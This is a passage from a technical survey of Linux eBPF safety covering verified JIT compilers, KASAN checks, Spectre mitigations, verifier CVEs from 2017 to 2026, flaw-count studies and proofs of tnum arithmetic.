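Wang and colleagues built Jitk in 2014 for classic BPF and a small language for monitoring sockets. They wrote it in Coq, a system for machine-checked proofs, on top of CompCert, a C compiler that already had such a proof. Jitk produces code for x86, ARM and PowerPC. It replaced the part of Linux that runs seccomp filters, and programs such as OpenSSH worked with it unmodified. Coq turns the compiler into OCaml code, which cannot run in the kernel. As Nelson explains, Jitk therefore ran as an ordinary process and depended on the OCaml runtime, an assembler and a linker, none of which its proof covered.

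In 2019, Nelson and colleagues began checking the compilers that Linux uses. Their framework, Serval, runs an interpreter for an instruction set on symbols that stand for all possible values. A solver then searches for values for which the bytecode and the machine code give different results. They checked only arithmetic and logic instructions, and found nine bugs in the RISC-V compiler and six in the 32-bit x86 compiler. All fifteen involved shifts or the upper half of a register. The kernel's compilers are written in C, so the researchers first translated them by hand into Rosette, the language that Serval uses, and a mistake in that translation could hide a bug.

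Jitterbug, which Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues (2020) presented in *Specification and verification in the field*, extended the method to jumps, memory accesses and calls. It found another 16 bugs in the compilers for x86-64, 32-bit x86, 64-bit and 32-bit Arm, and 64-bit RISC-V. One bug made the 32-bit x86 compiler emit only three bytes of a six-byte instruction, so the processor read the next three bytes of code as the rest of that instruction. The Linux developers accepted the fixes.

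Nelson and colleagues also wrote a new compiler for 32-bit RISC-V, which is now part of Linux. For some instructions, they used a program to search for a correct translation. In uw-unsat's example of 64-bit subtraction, the program tried longer and longer sequences and found a correct one with four instructions after about two and a half minutes. The search was too slow for multiplication and 64-bit shifts, so the researchers wrote those translations by hand and then proved them correct.

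The proofs still left much to trust:

- For the existing compilers, the researchers again translated C code by hand. For the new one, an unproved tool generates the C code from the checked version.
- The models of eBPF and of each processor have to be accurate.
- Only the 32-bit RISC-V proof covers the prologue and epilogue, and only in part. Proofs for calls exist for RISC-V and Arm but not for x86.
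- The table that records where each instruction's machine code begins has to be correct.

Five months after the Jitterbug paper appeared, Krysiuk disclosed CVE-2021-29154, a bug that violated the last assumption and affected two of the compilers that Jitterbug had checked. The error was in computing these positions, so the proofs could not have revealed it.

Shenghao Yuan and colleagues worked instead on RIOT, an operating system for microcontrollers, which rarely have hardware to protect memory. Their CertrBPF (2022) is an eBPF interpreter, so it has no translation to machine code to prove correct. They specified it in Coq, derived C code from the specification, and proved that the C code keeps programs within their own memory. In 2024 they added a JIT compiler that translates part of each program and leaves the rest to the interpreter. Its proof also extends to its C code. Unlike Jitk,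 these tools can run inside the operating system. Their proofs rely on Coq's proof checker and on CompCert's formal definitions of C and of the processor.

### How current the proofs are

Jitterbug checked six Linux compilers, but there is no sign that anyone has kept its proofs up to date. The University of Washington now provides the project page, UNSAT's *Jitterbug*, "for historical reference only". The proofs never covered the compilers for PowerPC and s390, among others, and developers have since added new ones, including one for 32-bit ARCv2 processors in May 2024, according to the change log for *root/include/linux/filter.h*.

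The compilers that Jitterbug checked have also changed. Arenas, for example, did not exist in 2020. Only instructions added by the JIT compiler confine arena accesses, so an error in those instructions would leave the accesses unprotected.

*Kops* (2026) proposes letting modules add native operations to the compiler. A module supplies each operation twice, as a bytecode sequence for the verifier to check and as native code for the compiler to emit. The verifier's check holds for the native code only if both versions do the same thing.

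### Catching bad accesses while programs run

Kernel developers can also look for errors by running programs under the kernel's own memory checker, KASAN (Kernel Address Sanitizer). It keeps one "shadow" byte for every eight bytes of memory, which records how many of the eight a program may use. A 123-byte buffer fills fifteen groups of eight and three bytes of a sixteenth, so its last shadow byte is 3. KASAN marks freed memory and the gaps between objects as forbidden. When GCC or Clang builds a kernel with KASAN, the compiler inserts a check of the shadow byte before memory accesses.

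KASAN does not check memory accesses by eBPF programs, because the kernel's JIT compiler generates their code after the kernel is compiled and does not add KASAN's checks. Lothoré has been working in 2026 to make the x86-64 JIT compiler insert them. His prototype adds eighteen instructions to a one-byte load, which save seven registers, call the KASAN function for loads of that size, and restore the registers. This overhead makes the feature too slow for normal use, and Bootlin's *eBPF at LSFMMBPF 2026* describes it as a tool for kernel developers.

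Because the program has already passed the verifier, a KASAN report points to a bug in the kernel. The verifier may have accepted a bad access, the JIT compiler may have mistranslated a good one, or a helper may have returned a bad pointer. In one of Lothoré's tests, a deliberately faulty kernel function returns a pointer to memory it has already freed, and KASAN reports the error when the program reads that memory.

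The patch in *bpf, x86* (Lothoré, 2026) skips accesses to the program's stack, where guard pages already catch an overflow, and special loads whose addresses may legitimately be invalid. Stack accesses are difficult to recognise because the JIT compiler has no information about what a register points to. The verifier tracks this, but the same instruction may use a stack pointer on one path and another kind of pointer on a different path.

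The prototype also left out atomic operations, such as the one `count_ports` uses to increment its counter. A later version covers them, according to syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), a log from an automated kernel-testing service. The log still listed the patch as under review on 21 August 2026. A reviewed version of the patch turns the checks on automatically in kernels with the standard software form of KASAN, as a Linux kernel mailing list message shows.

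KASAN can detect a wrong translation only if a test triggers it and the resulting access hits forbidden memory. The 65,536 counters of `count_ports` are adjacent in one block. If a translation error moved a write from one counter to the next, KASAN would report nothing, because the program may use the whole block. The same error would make a Jitterbug-style proof fail, because the machine code would write to a different address from the bytecode.

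## Containing speculative execution

Even correctly translated machine code can lead a processor to read memory that the verifier has ruled out. A conditional jump may depend on a value in main memory, which typically takes over 100 clock cycles to fetch. Instead of waiting, the processor predicts the outcome from earlier runs and continues along the predicted path, which is called speculative execution. It keeps the results if the prediction was right; otherwise, it discards them and continues on the other path.

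Discarding the results restores the registers but not the cache, the small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Anything the processor fetched on the wrong path stays there, and reading it again takes measurably less time. An attacker who can time these reads can find out which addresses the processor used. If an address depended on a secret, the timing reveals something about the secret. These are called Spectre attacks.

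### A skipped check in the packet counter

In `count_ports`, the test `if (tcp + 4 > end)` protects the two reads of the port number. Suppose thousands of ordinary packets have passed this test, so the processor predicts that the next one will too. Then a 60-byte packet arrives whose header-length field contains 15, the largest possible value. This makes `len` 60 and puts the port bytes at offsets 76 and 77, beyond the end of the packet. The program correctly returns at the test, but before the processor finishes the comparison, it may already have read both bytes, combined them into a port number and started the map lookup.

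If the program also read the counter's current value, the processor would load into its cache a line whose address depends on the two stolen bytes. A cache line is usually 64 bytes and so holds eight of these eight-byte counters. Finding out which line was loaded would therefore narrow the 65,536 possible values of the two bytes to eight.

`count_ports` can't reach past offset 77, so it can leak little. A program that accepts a larger offset from an attacker could reach much more.

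### The January 2018 disclosure

Horn (2018), of Google's Project Zero security research team, described three variants of the problem, which the team had reported to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. Variant 1 is the skipped bounds check. To use it against the kernel, an attacker needs kernel code that checks an offset, reads at that offset and then makes a second read at an address that depends on the value from the first. Horn had not found a usable example in the existing kernel, but ordinary users could load eBPF programs at the time, so an attacker could supply the code.

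On an Intel server processor with a standard Debian kernel, Horn's demonstration could read any address in a 4 GiB range of kernel memory at about 2,000 bytes per second. At that speed, copying the whole range would take about 25 days, but copying a 32-byte encryption key would take less than 0.02 seconds. The attack also worked through the interpreter, so switching off the JIT compiler didn't stop it on this processor. On one of the AMD processors, the attack worked only with the JIT compiler on.

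The verifier followed its own rules correctly, but it simulates a machine that executes one instruction after another, where no instruction after a failed bounds check runs. The real processor gives the same results but does extra work along the way, and the verifier's model included neither that work nor the cache. More precise ranges would not have helped, since the ranges were already right for every path a program could logically take. A proof of the JIT compiler would not have helped either, because Nelson's definition of a correct translation compares results, memory accesses and calls, but not their timing. Research on eBPF often still treats memory safety separately from side channels, which are indirect traces, such as timing, that can reveal data. For example, *SoK* (Huang, Sampson and colleagues, 2025) surveys the memory safety of eBPF but excludes side channels.

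### Masking indexes and offsets

The first defences rely on arithmetic instead of a conditional jump. A processor can run past a jump before its condition is known, but it can't use the result of a calculation before computing it.

For arrays, the kernel rounds the number of entries up to a power of two and clears the higher bits of the index before each access. For an array of 100 entries, it allocates room for 128 and applies a bitwise AND with 127 to the index. The access then stays inside the array's memory even on a mispredicted path. The masking adds one short instruction per access, and the rounding can almost double the array's size. The map `port_count` has 2^16 entries, so it needs no extra memory.

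When a program adds a variable number to a pointer, the kernel takes the limit that the verifier worked out from the program's own tests and enforces it again with arithmetic. Suppose the verifier has concluded that r1 is at most 60. The sequence, in outline, turns any larger number into zero before the addition:

```
                 r1 = 12      r1 = 200
ax = 60          60           60
ax -= r1         48           −140
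ax |= r1         60           −4
ax = -ax         −60          4
ax s>>= 63       all ones     all zeros
ax &= r1         12           0
r7 += ax
```

The signed shift copies the top bit into every position, which gives a mask of all ones for a permitted offset and all zeros for any other. The masking adds six instructions to the original addition. Kernel developers chose a simpler rule for the stack, requiring constant offsets, so the verifier rejects programs that index a stack array with a variable.

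Gerhorst, Herzog and colleagues (2024) report in *VeriFence* that the kernel, by design, lets programs speculatively read out of bounds in one case. They examined the memory layout in that case and found that it exposed no secrets.

### Following the wrong branch on purpose

Masking doesn't help when a register contains the wrong kind of value. Suppose a register holds a pointer if a flag is set and a number chosen by a packet's sender otherwise. The program reads through the register only if the flag is set, but if the processor mispredicts that test, it uses the sender's number as an address and may read from anywhere in the kernel.

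Kernel developers responded by making the verifier simulate mispredictions. When the values in the registers rule out one outcome of a conditional jump, the verifier follows that path anyway, because a processor can still enter it speculatively. It applies its usual rules there and rejects the program if it violates any of them.

This is safe but strict, since many forbidden operations would not leak anything. Gerhorst and colleagues measured the effect on 364 object files containing 844 programs, taken from the kernel's tests and examples and from projects such as Cilium, the Parca profiler and the Loxilb load balancer. With all the defences on, Linux 6.5 rejected 31% of the files, including 27 of the 50 from real applications (54%). Nearly all these programs were written for administrators, who normally load them without these defences. The researchers used them because few programs for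 ordinary users exist, which they attribute to the high risk of rejection.

A programmer can do little about such a rejection, because it results from the bytecode the compiler happened to produce and most programmers have never had to think about mispredicted branches.

### Barriers against stale reads

Spectre variant 4 involves stores instead of branches. A processor may execute a load before an earlier store to the same address has taken effect, so the load returns the old value. Suppose a program overwrites a number in a stack slot with a pointer, then loads the pointer back and dereferences it. The processor may briefly use the old number as an address.

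The verifier prevents this by inserting a speculation barrier (`lfence` on x86-64), an instruction that stops the processor from executing later instructions until all earlier ones have finished. It inserts a barrier after every store that initialises a stack slot or replaces a number with a pointer. In `count_ports`, the store that puts `port` on the stack for the lookup would need one. No barrier is needed when one number replaces another, because masking already keeps both within bounds.

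These barriers never cause the verifier to reject a program, but they slow the program down even when the processor predicts correctly. Gerhorst and colleagues found that barriers made up 1.0% of the instructions in all the programs and 2.2% in the application programs. On 64-bit Arm, the kernel omits these barriers because firmware handles variant 4.

Gui (2026) reported in *Fix stack slot index for Spectre v4 nospec checks* that the verifier, when deciding which stores need a barrier, numbered the bytes of a stack slot one way to check a store and another way to record it. If a program set the lower half of a slot to zero and then wrote to the upper half, the verifier could omit the second barrier. Starovoitov had applied the fix by 21 June 2026, according to a kernel mailing list message.

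### Barriers instead of rejections

Gerhorst and colleagues proposed using the same barriers for variant 1. Their modified verifier, VeriFence, still simulates mispredicted branches. When it finds a forbidden operation on such a path, it puts a barrier before the operation and stops following the path, because a processor that has taken the wrong branch never gets past the barrier. VeriFence also stops at barriers it inserted earlier for other reasons, which saves work and avoids adding more barriers.

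In the example with the flag, VeriFence puts one barrier before the read. The path that skips the read does nothing forbidden, so it needs none. The results for the 364 files were:

| Reason for rejection | Linux 6.5 | VeriFence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type of value on a speculative path | 15% | 0% |
| Variable offset into the stack | 7% | 1% |
| Access to memory or registers closed to the program | 5% | 0% |
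| Too much work for the verifier | 4% | 3% |
| All files | 31% | 4% |
| Application files only | 54% | 0% |

The 15 files that VeriFence still rejected all came from the kernel's own tests. But the prototype ran with the verifier's limits raised by a factor of 4, and by a factor of 32 for Parca, so some applications might not load under the normal limits.

The researchers measured the overhead on a six-core Intel processor from 2017. They ran 43 tracing tools beside Memcached, an in-memory data store, and found no measurable slowdown. Parca's eBPF program took 16% longer with the variant 4 barriers and 62% longer with both kinds. But the program used only about 1% of the processor's time, so Memcached lost 0.8% of its throughput at 1,999 samples per second.

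Loxilb lost slightly more than 1% of its throughput with TCP traffic, almost entirely because of the variant 4 barriers. With SCTP, a less common network protocol, it lost 14%, compared with 2.7% for the variant 4 barriers alone. Linux has no helper for recomputing the checksum of a redirected SCTP packet, so Loxilb's eBPF program has to do this itself and spends far more time in code that the barriers slow down than it does with TCP.

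Gerhorst (2025), in *Mitigate Spectre v1 using barriers*, turned the prototype into kernel patches and reported that the main results on rejections still held on Linux 6.14. According to the Linux kernel log, Torvalds merged the change for Linux 6.17 on 30 July 2025. The change slows only programs that earlier kernels would have rejected, except on PowerPC, where other programs can also slow down because the kernel developers made every existing barrier cover both variants. The new verifier still rejects very complex programs and those with variable stack offsets. Gerhorst notes that such a program may load on a processor without the vulnerability but not on one with it.

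The change also weakened protection on some less common processors. Unlike rejecting a program, which works on any machine, inserting a barrier works only if the JIT compiler emits a suitable instruction for it. The Linux kernel commit lists x86, 64-bit Arm and 64-bit PowerPC as covered and MIPS as the only architecture known to be at risk. On MIPS, the verifier may now accept a program it used to reject, even though the compiler emits no instruction for the barrier. The developers considered this acceptable because Linux disables unprivileged eBPF on MIPS by default.

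### What the kernel skips for privileged users

By default, the kernel skips all the defences described so far (the masking, the simulated mispredictions and the barriers) if the user loading the program has `CAP_PERFMON`, a permission that allows kernel tracing. Root has this permission, so `count_ports` runs without the defences when root loads it. The kernel's developers assume that an administrator would not attack the machine on purpose.

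Gerhorst and colleagues object that an administrator can load a vulnerable program by accident. The dangerous pattern is not visible in the C source and may appear only after the compiler optimises the code. People also write many tracing programs on the spot and never review them. An attacker who controls a vulnerable program's input, for example by sending packets, might be able to use the program to read kernel memory. Nobody knows how many privileged programs are exploitable, because no tool reliably finds such patterns without false alarms. If the verifier inserted barriers instead of rejecting programs, a cautious administrator could turn on the defences for every program.

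The protection against Spectre variant 2 stays on for everyone. This variant exploits indirect jumps, whose target address comes from a register or memory. An attacker trains the processor to predict the wrong target, so it speculatively runs kernel code of the attacker's choice. eBPF programs cannot make indirect jumps themselves, but the kernel makes some on their behalf. On affected processors, the kernel replaces these jumps with retpolines, instruction sequences that keep the processor from using its normal prediction.

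### Filters as a way to mislead the predictor

Newer processors have hardware meant to stop applications from planting jump targets for the kernel. In March 2022, researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam published an attack called Branch History Injection that got around this protection on Intel and Arm processors. A processor predicts a jump's target partly from the branches it has recently taken (the last 29 on the Intel processor that Horn studied). An application could still shape this history before entering the kernel and so make the processor pick the wrong one of the kernel's own targets. The researchers used unprivileged eBPF to put code that leaks data at such a target.

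Linux developers made the kernel report a machine as vulnerable if it relied on the hardware protection while unprivileged eBPF was enabled. Intel recommended disabling unprivileged eBPF. In 2024, the same research group found code in the kernel itself that the attack could use, so it no longer needed eBPF. Linux then began clearing the branch history on affected Intel processors when an application makes a system call.

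The group's Training Solo attacks, published in May 2025, avoid that defence by training the predictor from inside the kernel. One of them uses classic BPF filters, which ordinary users can still attach to their sockets or system calls on machines where unprivileged eBPF is off. A filter's author chooses its jumps and so controls the branch history they leave. Bounds checks and masks wouldn't stop the attack, because the filter doesn't need to read any forbidden memory. Linux developers changed the x86 JIT compiler to clear the branch history at the end of every classic filter that an unprivileged user loads, and added a similar step for 64-bit Arm.

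## How unsound checks let unsafe programs through, 2017 to 2026

Spectre attacks work even when the verifier tracks every register correctly. But the verifier has also made errors in tracking registers, and attackers can exploit these without relying on speculative execution. Nearly always, the verifier records one value for a register while the register holds another at run time, so a bounds check that uses the recorded value doesn't guarantee that the memory access is safe.

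Many of these errors have a CVE number, a public identifier for a security flaw. They fall into a few kinds, based on which step went wrong, and the same kinds were still appearing in 2026.

### Numbers that come out wrong

An ordinary eBPF instruction that loads a constant has room for only 32 bits. A 64-bit move fills the upper half of the register with copies of the constant's top bit, while a 32-bit move fills it with zeros. In CVE-2017-16995, the verifier treated both as 64-bit moves. After `w1 = -1` it recorded −1, which is 2^64 − 1 when read as unsigned, but the register held 2^32 − 1. A later check for equality with −1 therefore succeeded in the analysis but failed at run time, so the program could execute instructions that the verifier had skipped as unreachable. Jann Horn's fix added seven lines to make the verifier distinguish between the two kinds of move.

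CVE-2020-8835 came from a change meant to make the verifier reject fewer safe programs. In late 2019 the verifier tracked ranges only for whole 64-bit registers, so it could infer little from comparisons of their lower halves. A Linux kernel commit added a function meant to compute the lower half's range from the register's 64-bit minimum and maximum. The function took the lower half of each bound and used the results as the bounds of the new range.

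A four-bit register with two-bit halves shows why this fails. Suppose its value is between 1 and 5, or 0001 and 0101 in binary. Both ends of the range have the lower half 01, so the function would treat the lower half as always 01. But the range also includes 2, 3 and 4, whose lower halves are 10, 11 and 00.

Paul (2020), in *CVE-2020-8835*, describes the same error at full size, with a register r2 that really contains 2:

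| Step | Real value | Verifier's record |
|---|---|---|
| r2 comes from a map | 2 | unknown |
| tests show that r2 is between 1 and 2^32 + 1 | 2 | 1 to 2^32 + 1 |
| a 32-bit comparison of r2 | 2 | lower half is exactly 1 |
| `r2 &= 2` | 2 | 0 |
| `r2 >>= 1` | 1 | 0 |

The verifier's record is correct but imprecise until the 32-bit comparison, and wrong from then on. After two more instructions, the verifier records r2 as exactly 0 when it actually holds 1. The error carries over to everything the program computes from r2.

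Manfred Paul demonstrated the bug at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in March 2020, using it to go from an ordinary account to root. A fuzzer had independently found a problem in the same function, according to the Linux kernel patch for version 5.4. The developers removed the function instead of repairing it. It was written for Linux 5.5, but Beattie (2020), in *CVE-2020-8835*, notes that the developers had already copied it into the stable 5.4 series, and Ubuntu had taken it from there for its 5.3 kernels.

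The 32-bit ranges added in Linux 5.7 were the proper solution, but the verifier now had to carry information between them and the 64-bit ranges, and three more bugs followed.

In CVE-2020-27194, the verifier's rule for bitwise OR set the signed 32-bit range by truncating the 64-bit minimum and maximum to their lower 32 bits. For a register between 1 and 2^32 + 1, both limits become 1, so the verifier wrongly treats the register's lower 32 bits as the constant 1. The fix made the rule use the 32-bit minimum and maximum instead.

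CVE-2021-31440 came from how the verifier derived limits for the lower 32 bits of a 64-bit register. If a program had shown only that the whole register was at least 1, the verifier could conclude that the lower 32 bits were also at least 1. That is wrong for 2^32, whose lower 32 bits are 0. If the program then tested that the lower 32 bits were at most 1, the verifier recorded their value as exactly 1. The eBPF maintainer Daniel Borkmann changed the rule so that the 64-bit limits carry over only if both fit into 32 bits, and the verifier's log for the same test program now shows a range of 0 to 1.

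CVE-2021-3490 came from a case that two verifier functions, one for 32-bit values and one for 64-bit values, both failed to handle. The Linux kernel commit that fixed it gives an example in which the upper half of register r2 is unknown and the lower half is 1. The program combines r2 by bitwise AND with the constant 2^32 + 2, so the lower half becomes 1 & 2, which is 0. The 32-bit function skipped recording this result because both lower halves were constants, and its code relied on the 64-bit function to handle constants. The 64-bit function did so only when every bit of both registers was known. The lower half therefore kept its old minimum of 1 but ended up with a maximum of 0.

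Such a range is an invariant violation, as in the later Cilium failure. Here, though, it arose on a path that real runs take, and the verifier based later inferences on it.

### A pointer type missing from a list

Until CVE-2022-23222, the verifier used a list of forbidden types to block arithmetic on possibly null pointers that hadn't been tested, and it allowed every other type. Linux 5.8 introduced a type for the result of a helper that reserves space in a ring buffer (a map that passes records to an application in order), but nobody added it to the list.

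Chen and colleagues trace a program that copies the untested pointer from r0 to r1, adds 1 to r1, and then tests whether r0 is null. On the path where it is, the verifier concludes that r1, as a copy of r0, must also be 0, but r1 is 1. This produces the same mismatch between 0 and 1, although no rule about ranges is wrong.

The fix replaced the list with a "may be null" flag that any pointer type can carry, and the verifier rejects arithmetic on every pointer that has the flag. A developer who adds a new pointer type can no longer create this vulnerability by forgetting to update a separate list.

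### Paths skipped by mistake

A small error in state pruning can have a large effect, because one wrong comparison can make the verifier skip checking all the code that follows. CVE-2023-2163 was an error in the precision marks, which determine the numbers the verifier has to compare.

Suppose a program tests that r9 is no greater than r6, and then adds r9 to a pointer. On the first path r6 is 8, so r9 is at most 8 and the access is safe. Because r9 ends up in an address, the verifier goes back through the instructions and marks r9 as precise. It should also mark r6, because r9 is safe only because r6 is small, but the bug leaves r6 unmarked. When a second path reaches the same point with r6 = 1,000, the verifier ignores the difference and skips checking the path, although r9 can now be as large as 1,000.

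Huang and colleagues explain this bug as a lost link between a pointer and the offset that a program adds to it, which is where the damage appears. The kernel's fix changes how the verifier handles comparisons, so that it marks both registers whenever it has to mark one.

Two CVEs from 2026 describe errors in how the verifier compares states. Since Linux 5.11, the field that stores a packet pointer's readable byte count can instead hold a negative code, which means the pointer is past the end of the packet. The comparison treated this code as an ordinary count, smaller than any real one, so a saved state with the code seemed to cover a new state with, say, 34 readable bytes.

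On the saved path, the verifier could predict how later tests against the packet's end would turn out, so it never checked the code that runs when there are enough bytes. The new path reaches that code, so the saved path does not cover the new one. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-43030* (2026), a record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, the error affected every kernel version from 5.11 until the fix in 7.0, as well as later releases in the 5.10 series.

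CVE-2026-53081 affects how the verifier compares links between registers that differ by a constant. The verifier records such a link by giving both registers the same identifier. Identifiers may differ between two states, but they must correspond, so that registers linked in the saved state are also linked in the new one. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081* attributes the flaw to an inconsistent mapping of these identifiers. The verifier could therefore accept a match even though the new state lacks a link. Testing one register would then give no information about the other, and the check made on the saved path would not apply.

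### Facts that have expired

The verifier sometimes fails to discard a record that was correct when made but no longer is. In December 2024, kernel developers fixed such an error, now numbered CVE-2024-58098. The verifier checks some functions in a program separately instead of rechecking them at each call. If such a function called a helper that could move the packet, the verifier still treated the caller's old packet pointers as valid.

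If `count_ports` called a function that can move the packet after the comparison with `end` but before reading the port, the comparison would refer to memory that might no longer belong to the packet. The verifier would still allow the two reads. An honest programmer could easily make this mistake. With the fix, the verifier first records every function that can move the packet, and a call to any of them invalidates the caller's packet pointers.

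CVE-2026-72111 affects programs attached to the hooks of the Linux Security Modules (LSM), where the kernel determines whether to permit an operation. When a program loads a hook's return value into a register, the verifier should set the register's range to the values that hook can return. According to BellSoft's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026), it instead narrowed the range already stored for that register. Suppose a hook can return anything from −4,095 to 0 and the register previously contained the constant 0. The only number common to both ranges is 0, so the verifier records 0, even if the hook returns −13. The fix clears the register first, as the neighbouring branch of the same function already did.

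CVE-2026-45903, the missing write flags in helper declarations, led to stale records too, in that case for the contents of the stack.

### Who could reach the bugs

Ordinary users could exploit the arithmetic bugs unless the administrator had turned off unprivileged eBPF. This was true of CVE-2017-16995 from Linux 4.14 onwards, according to Horn's patch, and of CVE-2020-8835, according to Beattie. Ubuntu's *CVE-2020-8835* adds that systems using secure boot were protected because the kernel's lockdown feature stopped eBPF programs from loading. Any local user could also exploit CVE-2022-23222 where unprivileged eBPF was still on.

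Ordinary users can't exploit most of the later bugs. CVE-2023-2163 required permission to use the full range of eBPF features, because the verifier works out precision marks only for users with that permission and treats every number as precise for everyone else. An attacker inside a container that had been given this permission could still use the bug to break out. Even where unprivileged eBPF is on, ordinary users can load only two types of program. Neither type can use packet pointers or attach to LSM hooks, so these users can't exploit CVE-2024-58098, CVE-2026-43030 or CVE-2026-72111. Red Hat rates CVE-2026-53081 as moderate because its enterprise system restricts eBPF to root.

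Published severity scores don't always reflect the permissions an attacker needs. The records for CVE-2026-43030 and CVE-2026-72111 both list the required privileges as low and give scores of 7.8 and 8.8 out of 10. Those scores look too high, because both flaws require administrative permission.

### A larger sample

Individual cases show how the verifier fails, but not how often it fails or how its record compares with those of the other components. For their September 2026 study, Chen and colleagues collected 11,388 records from 2016 to 2025 and reduced them to 2,766 flaws. Of these, 2,439 came from fixes in the kernel's source code, 197 from CVE records and 130 from syzbot. The paper gives two counts of flaws by component, and the second omits more than 500 flaws without a clear explanation. The researchers also examined 642 flaws by hand to find the underlying mechanism.

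| Component | First count | Second count | Examined by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | 1,851 (67%) | 1,577 (71%) | 420 (65%) |
| Verifier | 520 (19%) | 389 (17%) | 114 (18%) |
| JIT compiler | 222 (8%) | 151 (7%) | 54 (8%) |
| User-space tools | 172 (6%) | 117 (5%) | 43 (7%) |
| Between components | – | – | 11 (2%) |

The shares are similar whichever count one uses. The most common causes of the 420 runtime flaws were faulty coordination between tasks running at the same time (135), bugs elsewhere in the kernel that eBPF programs can trigger (100), and objects that the kernel freed too early or never (80).

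The 114 verifier flaws divide much as the cases above do. Thirty were errors in reasoning about numbers, 29 concerned pointers and types, and 21 arose in merging states, pruning paths or rewriting the program. Another 14 came from wrong assumptions about helpers and kfuncs, and the remaining 20 were ordinary programming mistakes in the verifier's code. Arithmetic errors, which the famous exploits of 2020 and 2021 relied on, make up only about a quarter of the flaws in this sample.

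"Flaw" has a broad meaning here. The researchers selected kernel fixes by file location and commit message wording, and did not test whether the bugs were exploitable. In a check of 600 records from the final set, 96.7% belonged there, and about 5% of a sample of commits were duplicates. A mistake that took several commits to fix can also appear several times.

The data don't show who found most of the flaws or how, since fixes often omit this information. To see what automatic testing can find, the researchers ran Syzkaller, the fuzzer behind syzbot, for 72 hours on Linux 5.10, which has 514 known flaws in their data. About 140 million test inputs produced three kinds of crash, all caused by one thread using a ring buffer while another freed it. Syzkaller found no flaws in the verifier, although it executed 47% of the verifier's main file. This is consistent with the tendency of crash-based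 tests to miss wrongly accepted programs.

### What a count of CVEs shows

Huang and colleagues count 46 CVEs for the verifier from 2024 alone. In February of that year the kernel project took over the numbering of its own flaws, and it now gives a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, without first establishing whether an attack is possible. This contradicts the paper's claim that the maintainers had become reluctant to assign such numbers by then. A typical record, CVE-2026-43030, names Linux as the assigner and uses the text of the fix as its description.

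A jump in CVE totals after 2023 is therefore weak evidence that the verifier got worse. Some increase in bugs would be unsurprising, since the verifier had grown to more than 22,000 lines by Linux 6.11, eleven times its original size according to Huang and colleagues. But the totals can't be used to tell how much of the jump came from that growth and how much from the new policy.

CVE numbers also don't correspond one-to-one with mistakes. The packet-pointer error of 2024 has three numbers, one for ordinary functions, one for functions that another program replaces, and one for tail calls. CVE-2026-45903 covers faulty declarations of several helpers.

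The details in the records also need checking. *CVE-2017-16995* (2017), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the flaw as affecting Linux "through 4.4", but the version table on the same page starts at 4.9. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-38060*, on a 2025 flaw in how the verifier handles program states, lists three severity scores: 4.4 from Red Hat, 5.5 from NVD and 7.8 from the central CVE site. Red Hat assumes an attacker with high privileges, while the other two assume low privileges. Only the 7.8 score accounts for an attacker possibly reading or changing data.

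Counts of flaws can lead to opposite conclusions about which part of eBPF is weakest. Huang and colleagues call the verifier the most vulnerable part by number of CVEs, whereas Chen and colleagues find more than three times as many flaws in the runtime as in the verifier. The two groups count different things, and Huang and colleagues also blame the verifier for many errors that occur in other components. They cite 325 memory errors that syzbot had reported since 2016, and argue that each shows a failure of the verifier because the program that triggered it had passed. But if a program calls a helper correctly and the helper corrupts memory, the verifier has applied its rules as intended, and the mistake is in the helper.

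## Testing and proving the verifier

Researchers can't tell from the number of past flaws how many remain in the verifier. Testing can uncover an unsafe program that the verifier accepts, but ruling out all such programs requires a proof. Researchers have proofs for only some parts of the verifier.

A full proof would follow a run one instruction at a time. At the start, the verifier's state correctly describes the machine's real state. If every instruction keeps the description correct, and the verifier allows only instructions that are safe in every state it describes, then no accepted program can break the rules. Each part of the verifier has its own share of this argument:

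| Part | What a proof has to show | Proofs for Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Value arithmetic | the new description contains every possible result | yes, up to 7.1-rc1; only some operations for the cnums of 7.2 |
| Branch refinement | a value that passes a test stays in the description | yes, up to 7.1-rc1 |
| State pruning | whatever is safe from the saved state is safe from the new one | none known |
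| Pointer rules | every allowed access lies in live memory of the right type | none known |
| Helper contracts | each helper does only what its declaration allows | none known |

Most of the work has gone into arithmetic and branches because that code is self-contained. Its functions take and return a few numbers and touch nothing else in the kernel. Many helpers, by contrast, call dozens of other functions, so a proof that they match their declarations would have to cover much of the kernel.

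### Proving one rule

Let *f* be an operation on ordinary numbers, and let *F* be the verifier's rule for the same operation on tnums. The rule is sound if, for all tnums *P* and *Q*,

*f*(*p*, *q*) is in *F*(*P*, *Q*) for every *p* in *P* and every *q* in *Q*.

The result must also be a proper tnum, with no bit set in both the value and the mask.

Bitwise AND, which `count_ports` uses to mask the header length, is a small enough case to prove in full. For two tnums a and b, the kernel computes:

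```
alpha = a.value | a.mask     // bits that can be 1 in a
beta  = b.value | b.mask     // bits that can be 1 in b
value = a.value & b.value    // bits that must be 1 in both
mask  = alpha & beta & ~value
```

AND treats every bit position separately, so it is enough to prove the condition for one position. Take any *p* in a and any *q* in b:

- If the result's value bit is 1, that bit is 1 in both `a.value` and `b.value`. It is therefore 1 in *p* and in *q*, and so in *p* & *q*.
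- If the value and mask bits are both 0, then `alpha` or `beta` has a 0 there. At least one of *p* and *q* must have a 0 in that position, and so must *p* & *q*.
- If the mask bit is 1, the result allows both 0 and 1, so it cannot be wrong.

The last line of the code keeps the value and the mask apart, which completes the proof for numbers of any width.

A rule that always returned "every bit unknown" would be sound but useless. The AND rule is both sound and optimal. It marks a bit unknown only when both inputs can have a 1 there and at least one can also have a 0, so the resulting bit can be either 0 or 1.

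### Proofs for tnum arithmetic

Addition is harder to prove correct because each bit of the result can depend on carries from lower bits. In 2022, Harishankar Vishwanathan and three others published proofs that the kernel's tnum addition and subtraction are sound and optimal, as Edamana and colleagues recount. They used an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, for fixed-width numbers and wrote the proofs for all widths by hand. They also designed a more precise multiplication, which the kernel adopted.

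The solver could handle multiplication only up to eight bits, while the kernel works with 64. There are about 43 million pairs of eight-bit tnums and about 10^61 pairs of 64-bit ones. The solver therefore could not find errors that appear only at larger widths.

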